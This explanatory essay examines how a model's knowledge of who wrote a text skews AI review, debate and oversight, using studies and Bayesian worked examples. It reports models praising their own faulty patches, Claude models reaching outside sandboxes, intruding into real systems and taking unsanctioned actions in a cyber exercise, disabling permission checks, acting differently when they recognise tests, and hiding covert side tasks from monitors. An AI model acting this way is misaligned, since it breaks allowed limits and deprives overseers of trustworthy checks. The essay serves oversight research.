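Anonymous models can reveal who they are when asked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 64 unreleased models from ten companies by asking unnamed models on Arena for their identity. Another 14 gave no usable answer. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so direct disclosure should have little effect on the ratings.

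Arena can't discard votes in the same way when an answer's style reveals which model wrote it. In a test reported in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), a classifier correctly identified the source of 22 to 30 of every 30 answers from the site. Ordinary voters are unlikely to match that, but someone who uses one chatbot every day may well recognise its style. Hiding names therefore protects the ratings better against casual brand loyalty than against people who set out to identify a model.

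Requiring every model to answer in plain text would remove the most visible clues to authorship but leave most of the evidence. When Sun and colleagues told four models to avoid lists, bold text and other formatting, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96% to 91%.

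## Models that review work from their own conversation or from other agents

An AI model can also learn who wrote something from where the text sits in a conversation, even when no label names the author.

A chat model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers separating the turns. User turns contain what the person or program using the model has sent, and assistant turns contain the model's replies. If a developer asks a model to write a program and then asks in the same conversation whether the program is correct, the program is in an assistant turn, which marks it as the model's own work. If the developer instead pastes it into a fresh context, meaning a new conversation with none of the earlier turns, the program is in a user turn, and nothing there indicates who wrote it.

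The difference affects a lot of software because AI review of AI-written code has become routine. Anthropic runs AI reviewers on nearly every proposed change to its code, according to its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, though a person still approves each change.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models correct an error less often when it appears in their own turn than when it appears in the user's. When the user's message claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, the model replied that it is 2. When Tsui wrote the 3 into the model's own turn, the model ended its reply without correcting it. Across about 2,000 problems, from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics, 14 open models with no special training in reasoning recovered from errors in their own turn 64.5% less often on average than from the same errors in a user turn. For example, a model that recovered from 80% of the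 errors in a user turn would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own turn. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, so the models could often find the mistakes they had left uncorrected.

The two conditions differ in more than authorship, though. A user who states a wrong answer invites a reply, while a model in the middle of its own turn only has to continue it. Unlike a reviewer, the model has not been asked to judge anything.

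### The same patch in three places

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) is named for a model's tendency to rate work more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier turn. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, partly on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that check whether a fix works. Each model wrote a patch (a proposed fix) and was asked directly to rate its correctness out of 10. The patch appeared in a user turn in a fresh context, in an earlier assistant turn, or in the same reply as the rating.

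The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

The last column of the table converts AUROC into approvals. The conversion assumes that the ratings of passing and failing patches follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the developer sets a cutoff that approves 95% of the passing patches.

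| Where the judge sees its own patch | AUROC | Failing patches approved (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 5% |
| Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 | 37% |
| Same reply as the rating | 0.89 | 46% |

The ratings of failing patches rose most, while those of working patches changed less. If every patch had gained the same amount, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.99 and the developer could have fixed the problem with a higher cutoff. Because the ratings of failing patches moved closer to those of working ones, a higher cutoff would also reject more working patches.

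This drop can't come from the judge misunderstanding the problem, because the model rated the same patch in every position and could tell in a fresh context that the patch was bad. GPT-5's leniency towards its own code in Pombal and colleagues' experiment could have come from such a misunderstanding.

The figures seem to describe one judge, not an average of all ten, so they are better read as an example of how large the effect can get. The paper is inconsistent about which model that judge was. The tasks were also short, so the results don't show what happens in a conversation that lasts for hours.

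Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias sometimes weakened when the reasoning was long. They suggest this happens because the patch then seems less like something the model has just written.

### Why a stated author matters less

Telling the judge who wrote the patch had little effect. In a fresh context, the judge was told that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each judge's average ratings across these three conditions usually stayed within about half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Putting the patch in an assistant turn changed the ratings much more.

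Relative to the scale, half a point out of ten is only slightly less than the effect of Chae and colleagues' "your own selection" label, so the two studies don't really conflict. Khullar and colleagues call the effect weak because they compare it with the effect of position. Attribution may also affect coding agents less than judges of prose. In Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling*, two agents rated Python snippets credited at random to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody, and neither favoured code credited to its own company.

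Placing text in the assistant turn doesn't produce the bias on its own either, at least for code. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patches there, as if the judge had written them, the AUROC was 0.99. It was also 0.99 when the judge reviewed its own patches in a fresh context. It dropped sharply only when the judge had written the text and the conversation presented it that way. Perhaps the judge recognises its own style, which the previous section showed some models can do to a degree, or perhaps a conversation is more coherent to continue when the model did write the earlier part. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

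This makes the problem easy to miss, because developers usually test an AI reviewer on a fixed collection of work by people or other models. Here, a developer would measure 0.99, choose a cutoff to match, and then use the reviewer on its own patches, where it scores 0.92 or 0.89. Given the paper's inconsistency, part of this gap may come from comparing two different judges. Better support comes from a grid in which each model rated its own patches and those of every other model. The inflation was concentrated where models rated their own. Khullar and colleagues saw similar leniency when models rated how risky an action was, in some settings even when the action wasn't their own.

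### What a fresh context recovers

If the conversation causes the leniency, reviewing in a new conversation should remove it. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a new conversation also helps a reviewer find more mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, documents and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors, then reviewed them under four conditions. The score, F1, combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of real errors found.

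| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 21.7% |

Only the gap between the top and bottom rows is clearly larger than chance would produce. Song first reported that the fresh review beat all the others, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records might not have been genuine model output. The fresh reviews were also in English and the same-conversation reviews in Korean, so any difference between them could be partly due to language. A second look seems to work better in a new conversation, but the study supports little beyond that.

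The gain may have been small partly because the errors were planted, so the model had not made them itself. Khullar and colleagues found that judges were most lenient towards their own code.

A fresh context also can't supply knowledge the model lacks. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes. They had to produce the right answer, which is harder than giving a low rating, so the result doesn't contradict the 0.99 for code. But it suggests that a model that gets something wrong will often get it wrong again, wherever the text appears.

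An engineer at Anthropic who built a system for writing whole applications also found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, especially on matters of taste such as visual design. Having a separate agent judge the work helped, but that agent was still generous to text and code written by an LLM. Early versions of the judge identified real faults, argued that they were minor and approved the work anyway. The engineer had to rewrite the judge's instructions several times, but this was much easier than making the original agent critical of its own work.

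Anthropic's guide to its coding tool, Claude Code, recommends a reviewer that sees the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. It also warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so stricter instructions can lead to false reports instead of missed problems.

### Debates between copies of a model

In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own before a majority vote. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) examined what the agents do when they disagree. Each debate had five copies of one model, and each copy saw one other copy's answer. The standard prompt introduces the agent's previous answer with "This was your most recent opinion" and then gives the other agent's answer.

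Choi and colleagues model an agent as having a certain amount of belief in each possible answer. Reading an answer adds to the belief in it, and the amount added depends on who gave it:

chance of choosing an answer = (prior belief in it + weight of the agent who gave it) / total

Suppose an agent has 4 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in its peer's. It adds a weight of 1 to its own answer and 3 to the peer's, so each ends up with 5 units. The agent will switch to the peer's answer half the time, which looks neutral. But if it could not tell which answer was whose, it would add the same weight to each, say 2, leaving its own answer with 6 units and the peer's with 4.

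To isolate the effect of knowing who spoke, the researchers subtract the rate of staying from the rate of switching, once with the speakers labeled and once without. The Identity Bias Coefficient is the labeled result minus the unlabeled one, which in the example is (0.5 − 0.5) − (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.2. A positive coefficient means the labels made the agent more likely to defer to its peer, and a negative one means they made it more likely to keep its own answer.

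Removing the labels means listing both answers as numbered opinions in random order. The table shows what agents did after a disagreement. The shares don't always add up to 100%, because an agent sometimes gave a third answer.

| Model and task | Marked: switched / stayed | Unmarked: switched / stayed | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medicine | 80% / 19% | 51% / 49% | +0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 54% / 39% | 39% / 55% | +0.31 |
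| GPT-OSS-20B, medicine | 62% / 38% | 51% / 47% | +0.20 |
| Mistral-7B, school mathematics | 23% / 54% | 30% / 46% | −0.15 |

Copies of the same model should on average have no reason to trust a peer's answer more than their own, so a neutral agent would switch to the peer's answer about as often as it kept its own. Qwen2.5-32B did almost exactly that once the labels were removed. Across five models and four sets of questions, 18 of the 20 coefficients were positive, indicating deference to peers. The two negative ones, indicating self-bias, both came from Mistral-7B. Deference grew stronger in a second round of debate.

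That result doesn't necessarily contradict Khullar and colleagues' finding, because the set-ups differ. Choi and colleagues' agents saw a rival answer, which Khullar and colleagues' judge did not. Choi and colleagues' prompt also quoted each agent's earlier answer back to it under a label, which is closer to stating who wrote the answer than to including it as a real earlier turn.

The coefficient probably measures more than the effect of the labels. The standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first, while the unmarked one shuffles the answers, and order alone can change a model's choice. The standard prompt also asks for an updated response in light of the "other agents' opinions", which may encourage agents to change their answers.

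### Fewer abandoned answers, about the same accuracy

On the medical questions, hiding the speakers' identities made Qwen2.5-32B 64.3% less likely to abandon a correct answer for a peer's wrong one, and 14.9% less likely to abandon a wrong answer for a correct one. Although the helpful reduction was much larger than the harmful one, the accuracy of the debates barely changed across the three models compared.

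The paper offers a proof that changing how often an agent keeps its own answer or copies its peer's shouldn't be expected to change accuracy. If every copy has a 70% chance of being right, an agent that always keeps its own answer is right 70% of the time, and so is an agent that always copies its peer. The proof assumes that agents can't tell a good argument from a bad one, but Qwen's figures suggest that it could to some extent. Perhaps too few questions produced a disagreement between a right answer and a wrong one for this to show in overall accuracy.

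The case for hiding who is speaking in a debate is that agents respond more to the arguments, but a developer shouldn't count on better answers, and sometimes the answers get worse. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which a Llama agent kept a correct answer when speakers were labeled and lost it when they weren't. In four of them, the agent had given a peer's flawed argument equal consideration and accepted it.

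To blind an AI reviewer, the developer has to delete names and also send the work in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it. If the reviewer also reads other agents' opinions, the developer has to number and shuffle them together with the reviewer's own earlier opinion. Any test of the reviewer should include work by the same model.

Hiding speakers could also hide expertise. Choi and colleagues tested this by telling some Qwen2.5-7B agents to act as a doctor and others as a general assistant. Hiding the speakers cut the rate at which agents adopted the doctor's answer from 52% to 35%, and the assistant's from 64% to 43%, a fall of one-third in each case. But both kinds of agent got about 80% of the medical questions right on their own, so the title "doctor" didn't indicate who was more likely to be right. The test therefore can't show what would be lost by hiding speakers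 when one of them actually knows more.

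## Whether an AI overseer should know which model it is judging

An AI overseer is a model that checks another model's work for mistakes or misconduct. A company might use several models as agents, which carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, and another to read their logs. An overseer that doesn't know which model produced a log can't knowingly favour models from its own family, and a famous name can't sway it. But it also can't consider how that model's earlier work turned out.

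Authors' names added little at the two conferences. But developers know far more about AI models than those reviewers knew about authors, because developers test the models, and the results can differ between models by a factor of ten or more.

### What a record is worth

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests that Anthropic ran in deliberately weakened sandboxes. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

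Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much that difference should matter to an overseer:

posterior odds = prior odds × strength of evidence

The odds of an event are the chance that it happened divided by the chance that it didn't. The prior odds are the odds before the overseer reads the log, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the model had misbehaved than if it hadn't.

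Suppose, purely for illustration, that the test rates are the prior chances of misconduct, and that the overseer finds something ten times as likely if there was misconduct as if there wasn't, such as an unexplained login. For Mythos 5.2, the 3.1% rate is odds of 0.032, which rise to 0.32, or a 24% chance of misconduct. For Mythos 5, the 39% rate is odds of 0.64, which rise to 6.4, or 86%. A blind overseer who thinks the log is equally likely to come from either model starts at the average rate, 21%, and ends at 73%.

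| How many times likelier the evidence is under misconduct | Known to be Mythos 5.2 | Known to be Mythos 5 | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (reassuring evidence) | 0.3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 (no evidence either way) | 3% | 39% | 21% |
| 10 | 24% | 86% | 73% |
| 100 | 76% | 98% | 96% |

A model's record matters most when the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. When the evidence is very strong, the overseer should suspect the model whatever its record, just as a referee who has checked every proof has little need to know the author's name.

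Suppose Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 each do 1,000 tasks, and an alarm goes off in half of the tasks with misconduct and in one in twenty of the others. Mythos 5.2 sets off about 64 alarms, of which 16 are real. Mythos 5 sets off about 226, of which 195 are real. A blind overseer who halts every task with an alarm stops about 210 cases of misconduct and 79 innocent tasks. An overseer who knows which model did each task could halt only the Mythos 5 tasks with alarms, which would spare 48 innocent tasks but let 16 cases of misconduct through. That is better only if a missed case does less harm than about three needless stops. A better use of the models' records would be to halt Mythos 5 automatically when an alarm goes off and have a person review the 64 alarms from Mythos 5.2.

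Anthropic itself treats models' records, good and bad, as evidence. Its *Risk Report* (2026) cites experience with earlier models as one reason to think its current ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests.

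### Which rate belongs in the formula

Those results all depend on the prior rate, and several are available. The 3.1% and the 39% probably come from Siren, a test that *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes. Siren gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and places something that would help with the task outside it. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. So the 3.1% presumably counts what a model did with what it found, and models left the sandbox in a much larger share of runs. If the overseer is looking for any escape, a prior of 25% is closer, and the same tenfold evidence gives 77% instead of 24%.

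The rate also depends on how a company sets up the agent. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, make models reach outside it up to 96% less often. If a model would otherwise escape in a quarter of cases, a 96% cut lowers the rate to 1% and the overseer's conclusion to about 9%.

In ordinary work the rates are far lower. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, or starting other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses). At a rate that low, evidence that multiplies the odds of such behavior by ten raises its probability to only about 0.1%. The comparison is rough, because a single task can involve many completions and monitoring misses things. Still, an overseer would raise many false alarms in routine office work if it assumed the rate from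 a test designed to elicit such behavior.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports another record for Mythos 5, from a different task. In an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate on that task could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%, which would put the overseer's conclusion between roughly 55% and 85%. The observed rate of 21% gives 73%, the same as the blind overseer's conclusion, so a small record from a different task may add nothing to the overseer's judgment.

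### Updates and shared names

A record describes one version of a model, and the next version may behave differently. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 differ more than tenfold in the sandbox test. In Anthropic's audits, Mythos 5.1 behaved better overall than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints but less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, so whether its record improved or worsened depends on which fault the overseer cares about.

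An outdated record can do more harm than no record. For example, an overseer's record might list a rate of 3.1% when an update has raised the true rate to 39%. Given evidence that multiplies the odds by ten, the informed overseer would then conclude 24%, when the correct answer is 86%. The blind overseer would conclude 73%, which is much closer. Anthropic's Risk Report acknowledges this danger, listing the possibility that models' tendencies change suddenly with scale among the limits of its argument.

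Model names are also an unreliable way to look up a model's record. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so filing records by name would split one model's history in two. Pogorelec reports that when Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic sends back an answer from Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. An overseer told that "Fable 5.2" wrote something might therefore be judging another model's work. The overseer needs to know the exact version that produced each response and the safeguards in force, and many logs won't show that.

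### Tests that the model recognised

A clean record means less if the model knew it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses figures from Anthropic's own audits. In these audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states goes through each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped something it did. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

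cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. A worst case is easy to calculate. Suppose the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 43% of the sandbox scenarios. The 3.1% then comes entirely from the other 57%, where the rate must be about 5.4%, and tenfold evidence gives 37% instead of 24%. If it recognised nine scenarios in ten, the rate in the rest would be 31% and the conclusion 82%.

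The same arithmetic limits how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 awareness could explain. Recognising 43% of tests would lower a rate of 39% to about 22%. Lowering it to 3.1% would require recognising more than nine tests in ten, so most of the drop is probably real if the audit figure applies to the sandbox. It may not, since the audits and the sandbox scenarios are different tests.

### Who compiled the record, and on what work

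Somebody has to decide what goes into a record. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained access to real systems. AI agents searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. That search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

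So Claude helped compile Claude's record. LLM judges have favored related models when ranking answers. Nobody has shown that this preference carries over to spotting break-ins, but it is a reason to have another company's model do the search. The search found all four known incidents, which is mildly reassuring. A search that caught each incident only half the time would find all four about once in sixteen tries, so this one probably catches well over half of incidents like those, but the result doesn't show how well it catches other kinds.

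A count of incidents also leaves out the circumstances. In the four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An overseer who sees only "four intrusions" is like the French recruiter who saw a gap in a résumé but not the address that would have excused it. Here too, the circumstances may not be a full excuse, since a model could have noticed that the systems were real, but the record should include enough detail for the overseer to judge.

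Good conduct on easy work causes the opposite error. The rule of succession estimates a failure rate from a short history by adding one to the number of failures and two to the number of trials. A model with 1,000 clean tasks gets an estimate of 0.1%. But if only 20 of those tasks gave it any opportunity to misbehave, only those 20 count as trials, and the estimate is 4.5%. Siren's tempting scenarios are useful because they supply the trials that ordinary work lacks. They would not catch a model that misbehaved deliberately but very rarely, and Anthropic's system card reports tests of whether its models can do that.

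### Ratings of past work among people

Uchida lists several experiments on what happens when evaluators see ratings of past quality. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), the economist Amanda Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers through an online marketplace and posted public evaluations of them. Both being hired and getting a more detailed evaluation improved the workers' later employment. Many had been unable to find work because they had no record, which they could get only by being hired. A newly released AI model is in the same position if overseers trust only models with a history.

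Seeing someone's record can also make people rely less on stereotypes. In *Reducing Discrimination with Reviews in the Sharing Economy*, Cui, Li and Zhang (2020) sent booking requests from invented guests to Airbnb hosts. Hosts accepted guests with African American-sounding names 19 percentage points less often than guests with white-sounding names. When guests had one positive review, the difference was no longer statistically detectable.

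Hiding a record while leaving the name in place had the opposite effect. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 invented job applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after laws stopped firms from asking about criminal records on application forms. At firms that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws and 43% more afterwards. Employers who could no longer see an applicant's record apparently guessed from race. An overseer told "Claude" or "Qwen" without any record for that version might similarly guess from the name, so a bare name is arguably the worst thing to give it.

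People don't judge track records evenly, though. Heather Sarsons (2017), in *Interpreting Signals in the Labor Market*, studied how American doctors refer patients to surgeons. After a patient died, doctors cut referrals to a female surgeon more sharply than to a male one. They also became less willing to refer patients to other women in her specialty, but they didn't extend a man's bad result to other men. An AI overseer with a similar bias would hold one model's failure against its whole family while treating another's as an isolated case.

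The ratings may also be biased. In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues (2017) found that workers' perceived sex and race were correlated with the reviews they received on two online marketplaces for odd jobs and freelance work. Customers who rely on those reviews can pass on the bias even if they have none themselves.

Whether bias against someone fades as their record grows depends on the source of the bias. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019), in *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, posted questions on a mathematics forum from accounts with men's or women's names and with different histories. Other users rated women's posts lower than men's when the accounts had no history, but higher when the accounts had a string of good ratings. The researchers attribute this reversal to mistaken beliefs, since users who expected less of women were more impressed by those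 who had done well. If the users had disliked women, a good record should not have reversed the gap.

Researchers don't seem to have tested how well LLM judges use a model's track record. The label experiments gave judges only a model's name, not its history, and the judges' uneven reactions give no reason to expect them to weigh a failure rate as Bayes' rule requires.

### Verdict first, name afterwards

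Evaluators can also score the work blind and then take the maker's name into account, as at the web search conference, which revealed names after the scoring. The programming-languages conference POPL adopted a similar system in 2012, in which reviewers learned the names after submitting their first review. Recording the blind scores lets organisers see who changed a score after learning the name, and in which direction. Neither conference measured how much the names changed the outcome.

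The Hubble Space Telescope offers better evidence. Panels of astronomers rank other astronomers' proposals for observing time. Proposals led by men had a higher success rate than those led by women in each of the eleven annual rounds that Neill Reid examined in *Gender-Correlated Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (2014). In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute, which runs the process, began removing the names. Panels now rank the anonymous proposals before reading a statement of each team's expertise to check that it could carry out the work. At that stage they can raise a concern that leads to a proposal's rejection, but they can't move a proposal up.

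In that first anonymous round, 8.7% of women's proposals succeeded, compared with 8.0% of men's. Only about 40 proposals succeeded, and one fewer success for women would have closed the gap, so this round alone is weak evidence. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-Anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, compared it with 15 earlier rounds and found that the earlier gap came mostly from male reviewers, who had rated women's proposals lower when they could see the names. Anonymity was not randomly assigned, so other changes could have contributed to the difference between the rounds.

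Applying Hubble's rule to AI would let a model's identity make an overseer more suspicious but never less. This would keep a good reputation from excusing bad work, but it would also lose some of the value of knowing the model's record. In the earlier example, learning that the log came from Mythos 5 could raise the blind overseer's 73% to 86%. Learning that it came from Mythos 5.2 could not lower the figure to 24%, so the overseer would still stop the 48 innocent tasks. The rule suits work where missing misconduct is much worse than interrupting an honest agent.

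An AI overseer also needs a different second stage from a human panel. If the developer reveals the model's name in the same conversation, the overseer's blind verdict appears there as its own earlier turn. Khullar and colleagues found that judges rate their own work more leniently when it appears that way, so the overseer might also defend its first verdict. The developer would avoid this by sending the verdict, the log and the record to a different model in a fresh conversation.

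### Keeping the record away from the grader

Developers could go further and never tell the grader which model it is judging. The grader would report only how strong the evidence is, and a separate program with access to the model's version would multiply that by the prior odds. The multiplication is simple, and a famous name can't bias it. Separating the two steps also prevents double counting. Suppose a grader is told that a log came from Mythos 5.2, allows for that model's good record, and reports odds of 0.32. If the program treats this figure as the strength of the evidence alone and applies the record again, the odds fall to 0.01, which lowers the probability from 24% to 1%.

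To make this work, the developer has to check on known cases how often each grader score appears with and without misconduct, then use those rates to convert scores into strengths of evidence. The conversion may differ from model to model. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what its written reasoning contains and at finishing covert side tasks without detection. Clean-looking reasoning is therefore less reassuring from that model than from one less able to hide misconduct. Suppose a model has a 39% prior probability of misconduct and produces an innocent-looking log. If such a log is ten times as likely when the model behaved as when it misbehaved, the chance of misconduct falls to 6%. If it is only twice as likely, because the model is good at hiding misconduct, the chance is still 24%. The program can hold a separate conversion table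 for each version if someone has gathered the cases to fill it.

Overseers can also use a model's identity to decide how much to check its work, without letting it affect how they judge what the checks find. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) did something close to this in *AI Control*. They treated GPT-4 as untrusted, had a weaker, trusted model rate how suspicious its code looked, and sent the most suspicious samples to people. They assigned these roles based on the models' capabilities, not on any record of misbehaviour. They did not test whether the weaker model would have done better or worse without knowing which model wrote the code.

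A model's record would help people choose which alarms to check. Suppose they have time for 100 of the 290 or so alarms in the earlier example. They find about 73 cases of misconduct if they pick at random, and 86 if they take only alarms from Mythos 5. But then nobody checks Mythos 5.2, so its record can't get worse however badly it behaves.

Uneven checking also distorts the record it is based on. If two models each misbehave in 5% of 1,000 tasks, and checkers review half of one model's tasks and a tenth of the other's, they will catch about 25 cases from the first and 5 from the second. Anyone comparing the totals will conclude that the first model is five times worse and should be checked even more. Dividing by the number of tasks checked fixes this, as long as the checkers chose those tasks at random. So every model, including the trusted ones, needs some random checks, and its record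 should be based on those results.

Each part of this arrangement has some support, from Hubble's panels to the experiments on labels, but nobody seems to have tested all of it together with AI overseers. Researchers could do so fairly cheaply, using logs in which they know whether misconduct happened. One overseer would see the logs without names, a second would see names, and a third would see names and records. A fourth would score the logs blind, and a program would combine its scores with the records. Some of the records should be deliberately out of date, since real ones often will be.
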